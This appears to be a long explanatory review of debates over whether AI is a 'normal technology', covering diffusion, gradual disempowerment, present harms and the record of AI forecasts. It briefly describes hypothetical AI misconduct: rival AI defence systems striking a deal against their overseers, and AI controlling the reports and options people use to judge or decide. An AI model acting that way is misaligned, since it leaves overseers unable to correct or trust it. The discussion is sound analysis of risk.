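Personal computers reached 20% of American adults within three years of the first mass-market product, while generative AI reached 40% within two. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison because computers were expensive, chatbots cost little or nothing to try, and the figures don't account for how many hours people spend on either.

Alexander and colleagues cite surveys of AI use in particular professions. In a 2024 study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in another study, use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Among programmers, 62% already used AI to help write code and another 14% planned to do so soon. Among government employees, 51% used it daily or several times a week. These surveys measured whether or how often people used AI, but not how much of their work it did or whether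 the work improved. All the figures are from 2024 or 2025, and Alexander and colleagues expected every one to rise.

They also explain why the speed limits failed to hold these people back. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts mostly still used simple statistical tools to make predictions about people. Alexander and colleagues answer that newer AI bypassed those institutions and reached their staff directly. A hospital that buys software to detect sepsis needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, but a doctor can get a second opinion on a treatment plan from a chatbot in a minute, without asking the hospital.

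All of this is compatible with slow economic change. Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepts that economic growth has been about average, that American unemployment is below 5%, and that employment and wages are rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate. At Anthropic, AI-written code waits for human review, which is a small example of how a gain from AI can be delayed.

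Hours of use are a poor measure of hazard, though. An official could take a bad policy from a chatbot in five minutes, and that could matter more than a million hours spent on routine emails. Alexander and colleagues mention press reports that American tariff rates might have come from an AI model, a claim the government denied.

### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project is a Californian research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at almost everything within a few years. Its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about AI that improves AI. Alexander and colleagues expect this to become a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, and to produce systems so capable that estimates based on present AI no longer apply. They expect AI to spread fastest among its developers, whose use of it drives the loop, because developers get each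 new system first, have few regulations to satisfy and need no training.

They also question whether the limits on learning are fixed. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay may come from how inefficiently current AI learns from data. If so, more efficient learning would shorten it. One reader of their post objected that evolution had already given teenagers skills of balance and movement. They also respond to the essay's assurance that progress will be gradual, arguing that Mount Everest is gradual too if measured a millimetre at a time, but is still dangerously steep.

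Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that they don't expect AI's abilities to stop improving, and that self-improvement would not change their conclusion. The obstacles to using powerful AI are mostly outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. Even with a better model, a drug trial or a change in the law would still take time. This is a good answer for medicine and most of the economy, but it is less convincing for software, where a system can often test and use its own work immediately.

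A second criticism is about control. Good passwords and filters are enough against an ordinary thief, but they offer little protection from a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still check whether their own employees work for the enemy. Alexander and colleagues think highly capable AI would require the same caution, because the defenders' own AI tools might work against them, a risk that spam filters don't pose. In the worst branch of their scenario, American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to defend against each other make a deal instead.

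Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But they also say that their arguments assume superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, an assumption their critics reject. The disagreement would be easier to resolve with evidence on whether monitoring and limited access still work as AI agents become more capable.

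Alexander and colleagues have a better case on speculative risk. Forecasters disagree greatly about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. In early March 2020, some people thought a global Covid pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. If research could show that a risk is zero, that is a good reason to fund the research, but not to act as if it had already shown this.

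Other critics question whether "normal" describes AI. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) considers AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Thompson makes the related point that even developers don't know in advance which dangerous abilities a new model will have. *AI is not normal technology*, published about a year after the original essay, suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the thesis is correct.

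A harder case is an AI system that makes most of a company's decisions. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations a week and the chief executive accepts 98 of them, usually without time to study the reasons. She can still refuse, but if the system also prepares the reports she uses to judge it, she has much less control than her formal authority suggests. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people would argue over whether such systems were conscious and deserved legal rights, questions nobody asks about electricity.

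Narayanan and Kapoor say their core claim is only that many steps separate AI's abilities from its effects on society, and that people can intervene at those steps. They call this a weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, and say they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Stated that way, the claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish whether people will intervene. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, which is both a prediction and advice. If companies gave agents broad permissions to save money, they would be ignoring the advice and making the prediction false.

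### Both forms on the three tests

The amplifier view is strongest on the pathway test. A fraudster with a cloned voice still has to persuade a victim to send money, and an epidemic that began with AI's help would spread like any other. But the marginal-risk method starts from known threats, and RAND's evidence on AI takeover was thin, so neither rules out a pathway that doesn't begin with a human wrongdoer.

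If risks are classified by scale and speed, a familiar hazard that AI amplifies can count as a distinct category. Kapoor and colleagues warned that AI-generated child abuse images might overwhelm the police, although the crime and the laws against it are old. In the telephone example, banks might be able to manage 600 victims but not 6,000. The claim that AI only amplifies existing hazards is therefore different from the claim that it creates no distinct category of risk, though people often treat them as equivalent.

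The test of failed defences has to be applied to each protection separately. A relative's voice used to be decent evidence of who was calling. Voice cloning has ended that, but a bank's one-day hold still works as well as it did before.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI fails all three tests, because misalignment is an engineering fault that people catch early, slow diffusion gives institutions time to adjust, and defences hold because people maintain them. Their account of misuse weakens the second point, since attackers can act immediately. The third depends on government work that Narayanan and Kapoor say has hardly begun. A sufficiently capable agent with goals of its own would undermine all three points, which is why much of the dispute is about whether such an agent is possible.

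## The view that the danger lies in slow and present harms

People could lose control of their societies even if no AI system schemed against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems do roughly what their owners ask, but human influence still shrinks because companies, governments and audiences stop needing people. The paper treats this danger as new, though it would develop gradually. Other critics reject the picture of a sudden catastrophe because they think talk of unprecedented dangers distracts from the harm AI is already doing and helps the companies that sell it.

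### Why institutions serve people

Governments, markets and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly to the fact that institutions need people to work and think for them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

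In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. So the economy is mostly people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because someone pays the customer for work too. If AI did the work, the money would go mainly to whoever owned the AI.

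Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without any human believers.

This outcome could happen even if few people wanted it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer manufacturer once robots can make hammers far faster than its staff. If the owner kept the staff on out of loyalty, competitors who bought the robots would take the business. The incentives start before robots are that fast, because companies must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such duties for AI, and young people have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect AI to take over.

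### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

The same thing could happen to a government. Suppose a country raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what people buy with them.

1. The government considers spending $5 billion a year on schools, which would make workers 10% more productive. This would bring in another $8 billion, so the schools pay for themselves even if the ministers care nothing about children.
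2. AI takes over most jobs. The economy booms and revenue rises to $300 billion, but only $15 billion of it comes from people's work. The same schools would now bring in $1.5 billion and lose $3.5 billion.
3. The remaining workers strike for a month in protest. At the start, a strike by all workers would have cost the government nearly 7% of its yearly revenue. Now it costs 0.4%.
4. The protests spread to the streets. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to attack a crowd, but the government has replaced many of them with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.
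5. To calm people down, the government pays everyone an income from its taxes on AI. Most people are better off than before, but they now depend on the government for money, and it depends on them for very little.

Kulveit and colleagues call the last step a shifted burden, because redistribution solves an economic problem by relying more on the state just when the state has less reason to care what citizens think.

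Their main evidence is the history of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. They contrast these with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers, and investment in education helped bring about democracy within two generations. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have shared a good deal of their oil wealth but little power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil wealth does not inevitably leave citizens with little power. Its example gives some support to the paper's practical advice to pass the tax laws before governments lose their reasons to do so.

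The process could end in relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but have little say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Wages would be a poor warning sign of either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. The good employment figures that Thompson cites are therefore compatible with their theory, but the theory is hard to test because bad figures would fit it too.

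According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people must also have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence, so dependence on AI and temporary loss of control are not enough. The country in the example hasn't reached that point if its citizens can still elect a different government.

### Ownership, votes and earlier machines

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic argument unconvincing because some people will still draw a large income from capital after wages disappear. Shareholders today collect dividends even though they rarely understand how their companies work.

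Kulveit and colleagues answer with an example from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, adds that owners might give up control voluntarily if their involvement only slowed the business. The aristocrats lost power to other people, though, so their example is better evidence that AI could change which people hold power than that it could disempower everyone. The forum post also concedes that only a small fraction of people will own much capital. Ownership could therefore keep humans in charge while leaving most of them with no influence.

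Votes are the other obvious protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher who has modelled the loss of human agency, calls one version of this "agenda control". For example, a parliament might vote freely among three pension plans without knowing that an AI system had discarded a fourth that most members would have preferred.

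Human civil servants can do this too, but a minister can question them, and they can't prepare the options for every committee in the country at once. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A falling override rate alone would be hard to interpret, since it could also mean the advice had improved.

One objection is that earlier machines changed people's work without making people unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues respond that those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex ones, but AI might be able to do the complex ones as well. In *Humanity may be experiencing the five stages of AI grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik says he long took comfort in the belief that judgement and imagination would remain human. He then asked a chatbot for advice to the American president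 on a shortage of home carers. It produced a detailed memo with costs and added a political strategy he hadn't asked for. This is one anecdote, and AI still accounted for a small share of working hours in the surveys Narayanan cites. Kulveit and colleagues' response is therefore a forecast about what AI will be able to do.

The most serious objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out political movements, backlash and conflict, all of which have changed the course of earlier technologies. He suspects that the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause a social upheaval before the technology arrived. Local opposition has already helped to cancel American data centre projects, which gives his argument a little support.

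Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this. They argue that companies which grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and that a country which holds back may fall behind those that don't. These are good reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

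### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, names the two pictures of how a catastrophe could happen. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her accumulative scenario ends in a crash, unlike the example of the prosperous country above.

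Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have ruined public debate, household devices are open to hackers, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

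The same attack might have done far less damage to a healthier world. Suppose a blackout becomes a catastrophe only if engineers can't restart the grid, the banks fail and governments don't cooperate. If each has, say, an independent 10% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. If years of smaller harms raise each to 50%, it is 1 in 8, even though the attack is no worse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that Covid-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become a global one. This reply is incomplete, because connections also carry vaccines, money and engineers, and the world recovered from Covid-19.

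Her distinction is more useful for policy. Decisive risks call for central control of the most advanced AI, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks call for many regulators who watch their own sectors and share what they find. The distinction also gives people who worry about human survival a reason to care about propaganda and surveillance. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already made a similar connection, arguing that the harms of existing AI could worsen other existential risks.

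### Whether a slow hazard can be a distinct one

The strongest reason to treat gradual disempowerment as a distinct kind of risk is that existing defences could fail against it. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work because people withhold something that those in power need, and they stop working when those in power no longer need it. Courts and elections might last longer, but people would have less leverage to enforce their outcomes.

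Oil states are a partial precedent on the pathway test. Oil replaced their taxpayers but never their clerks, judges and police, so the complete pathway would be new if AI became able to do nearly all of these people's work. The change is too slow to pass the speed test, but it could pass the scale test because it would weaken the institutions that would have to respond to it.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk does less well on the pathway test, because the harms it combines are familiar and financial crises have also come from combinations of small failures. An unrecoverable collapse would pass the test of scale by definition, but it is much less clear whether smaller harms can add up to one, and a thought experiment can't settle that.

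### Harms that AI does now

The linguist Emily Bender sees AI companies' warnings of catastrophe as part of their sales pitch. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes them as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*, she says companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". She is more concerned about privacy, the environmental cost of data centres and the effect of chatbots on mental health.

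Bender's co-author, the sociologist Alex Hanna, rejects the assumption that AI will replace workers. She says in Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025) that AI is more likely to "make your job shittier", because employers use it as an excuse to lay people off and rehire them as gig workers. If she is right, the state in the example will still need its taxpayers, but they will have worse jobs.

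The science writer Philip Ball argues against the AI industry in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026 after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. "The AI industry has been permitted to set the terms of debate," he writes. He thinks warnings of extinction flatter the people who give them by implying that AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses. He complains that journalists assumed the people who build the technology must know best and hardly questioned where the claims came from.

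Amber Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, an article for Tech Policy Press, that the terms used to describe AI "misdirect public concern, and derail legal and policy frameworks". Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates", for instance, suggests that it normally perceives the truth, even though it produces true and false sentences by the same process of prediction. John McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics.

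These critics are right that a company's claims about its own product deserve suspicion. An opinion piece in Undark adds that warning of a hypothetical danger costs a company less than fixing a present one. But a company can also profit from talking about a real danger. The suspicion also applies poorly to Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely, and to Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence came out eight years before ChatGPT. Ball says the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities, which leaves open how likely the catastrophe is.

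### Whether one worry displaces the other

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that such talk increases hype and investment or gives technology executives more prominence, and that this reduces what people do about those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each assumption. For example, ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the worry, and companies have also shown strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

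Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw the public's attention away from present harms. People who saw such warnings became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, and they consistently gave priority to bias, misinformation and job losses.

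This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that frightened people forget about everyday problems, but much weaker evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A person can worry about a second problem without worrying less about the first, but a committee with time for only ten hearings has to drop one to add another. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

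Experts don't divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them which three of 24 areas worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular area, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random. Concentration of power was second at 23.5%, and disinformation was third at 22.1%.

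The harms that Bender and Hanna describe give little reason to put AI in a distinct category. Intrusive employers, polluting industries and insecure jobs have long histories, so these harms fail the pathway test. Some could still pass on scale if chatbots harmed more people's mental health than clinics could treat, but the critics don't claim to have shown this. Existing defences such as privacy law and labour inspection still apply, though they may need more money and staff. Legal responsibility is the defence most at risk. The review of anthropomorphism warns that organisations may exaggerate how independent their AI systems are and so obscure the human decisions behind them. A court that accepted "the AI did it" as an excuse would weaken a defence that worked for earlier machines, but it could instead hold the company responsible.

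## Has AI progress outrun expert forecasts?

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities, such as the score a system will get on a mathematics test by a given date. Their record on its effects, such as how many jobs it will eliminate or how fast the economy will grow, is more mixed, and some of the best-known predictions of sudden change have failed. People who expect AI to become dangerous soon often say it has advanced faster than experts predicted, while people who expect slow change point to confident predictions that never came true. Both can be right, because they are usually talking about different kinds of forecast.

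### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day, so researchers give it a score. A common choice is the Brier score, in which the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in July 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that this would happen by then. "Superforecasters", who are people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, gave it a 2.3% chance.

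| Forecast | Score, since AI reached gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| AI experts, 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Someone who says 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, and 0.25 by saying either 10% or 50%.

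One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Even over a tournament, the worse forecaster can come out ahead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster loses to a noisier rival 24% of the time when they are compared on 50 questions.

### Tournaments on test scores

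In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of contest problems that his group had published, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

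| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

When the contest began, the best MATH score was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold. They had considered results as high as those on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. But they were unlucky with the timing on MATH, because the developers of Google's Minerva model published the record score on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high.

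Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. To check whether this mattered, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record that used different software. Samotsvety gave about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026. AI reached that score four years early, so the software can't be the main explanation.

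Forecasters did better once they had seen how fast scores could rise. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his own forecast from the year before. Metaculus forecasters did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

The Olympiad forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. For the AI questions, they examined how much probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

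| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four misses are weaker evidence than they look, because the same improvement in language models raised all four results, and anyone who underestimated it would have missed all four. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue.

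The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked experts to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

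That miss is also smaller than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The forecast for 2026 therefore differed from the result by about three problems. The problems also change from quarter to quarter, which may be why another tally gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

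### Benchmarks that ran out

When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what AI could do. Two years after the contest began, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own computer code scored 84.3%. (The contest did not allow calculators, so this result didn't count.)

AI scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of problems that can take mathematicians hours or days, have risen faster than Todd (2026) forecast in August 2025, when he was more optimistic than most of the expert panel. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. According to his *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest section, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics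 has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version 14 months later, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best systems.

Forecasters were surprised partly because steady improvement produces uneven gains in percentage scores. Suppose the odds that an AI system solves a typical problem triple every six months. A system that starts at 5% will score 14%, 32%, 59%, 81% and 93% on the next five six-monthly tests. The first gain is 9 points and the third is 27, although the odds triple each time. Forecasters who extend the early gains in a straight line will predict scores that are far too low by the middle of this period. Todd says he made this kind of mistake until late 2025.

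A high score on problems with known answers need not mean that AI can solve open ones, though Todd had expected a larger gap between these abilities. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Formal confirmation could take years. If the proof holds, it came about 28 years before the median date in the 2024 survey.

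### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it should be harder to exhaust. METR first times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that range from seconds to many hours. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve to their successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. For a model with a horizon of one hour and b equal to 1, the chance is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. All these times are how long skilled people take, and the AI may finish much sooner.

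In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line starts.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

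METR corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated that horizons double about every four months, or grow eightfold in a year.

By May 2026, METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Very few of those tasks take a person that long. If a model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, METR has to extrapolate to find the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%, and one more success on a long task can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

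The expert panel forecast the 80% horizon in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

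The median expert also gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, which would take under six months at the recent pace and about nine months at the pace since 2019. The experts therefore expected the trend to slow sharply after 2026. They may be right, but a slowdown that large needs more justification than the smaller one implied by the superforecasters' median of 2028.

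### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
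|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The date experts forecast moved by 17 years across the last three surveys. AI Impacts sent the latest survey to almost 20,000 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. About 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, so the result may be weak evidence of what the people closest to the newest systems think.

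The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 date for every *task*. This gap is hard to defend, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The same researchers thought AI would need until about 2054 to solve a major problem in mathematics, 12 years after their date for every task. Such answers are better read as evidence that researchers expect advanced AI sooner than they used to, rather than as estimates of a particular year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead, and summarises the forecasts as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

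Forecast dates have not moved steadily earlier, either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from an older poll of experts, and the latest survey is back to about the same dates. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. If it doesn't arrive by then, that won't show that his estimate was wrong. But the estimate now looks rather cautious, because the average expert in the 2026 panel gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did.

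The panel expects AGI much later than this might suggest. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

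The 2050 estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which these experts give an 80% chance. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), which suggests that they think AGI is as likely as not by around 2057, rather than 2050. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

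Forecasts built from a model can also be wrong by many years because of a modest error in a growth rate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing it would take to train human-level AI, and how soon developers could afford it. Her central date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of her assumptions held up but that the date now looks about 20 years too late. To illustrate the effect of the growth rate, suppose human-level AI needs 10 billion times as much effective computing as developers had in 2020. If the supply doubles every year, they will have enough in 2053, and if it triples every year, they will have enough in 2041.

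Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. The Metaculus community's median date for a first general AI system was about 2031 in early 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026, even though test scores rose quickly in between. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the Metaculus definition includes robotics, which lags behind, but leaves out the ability to carry out long projects. It also says the forecasters are probably unusually interested in AI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that the individual forecasters it tracks mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, and that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

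### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a very rapid takeoff, made dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in a July 2026 update. Both helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work.

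Progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For time horizons, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. A simple average of all the individual predictions gives 75% for 2025 instead of 65%.

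A score of 65% means that *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. But few other forecasters predicted progress nearly as fast, so AI still advanced much faster than most people expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at this rate the takeoff in their scenario would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect it to take somewhat longer, since computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly.

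Public figures did worse when they predicted changes in the working world. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts this as a miss, as well as Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but there were none.

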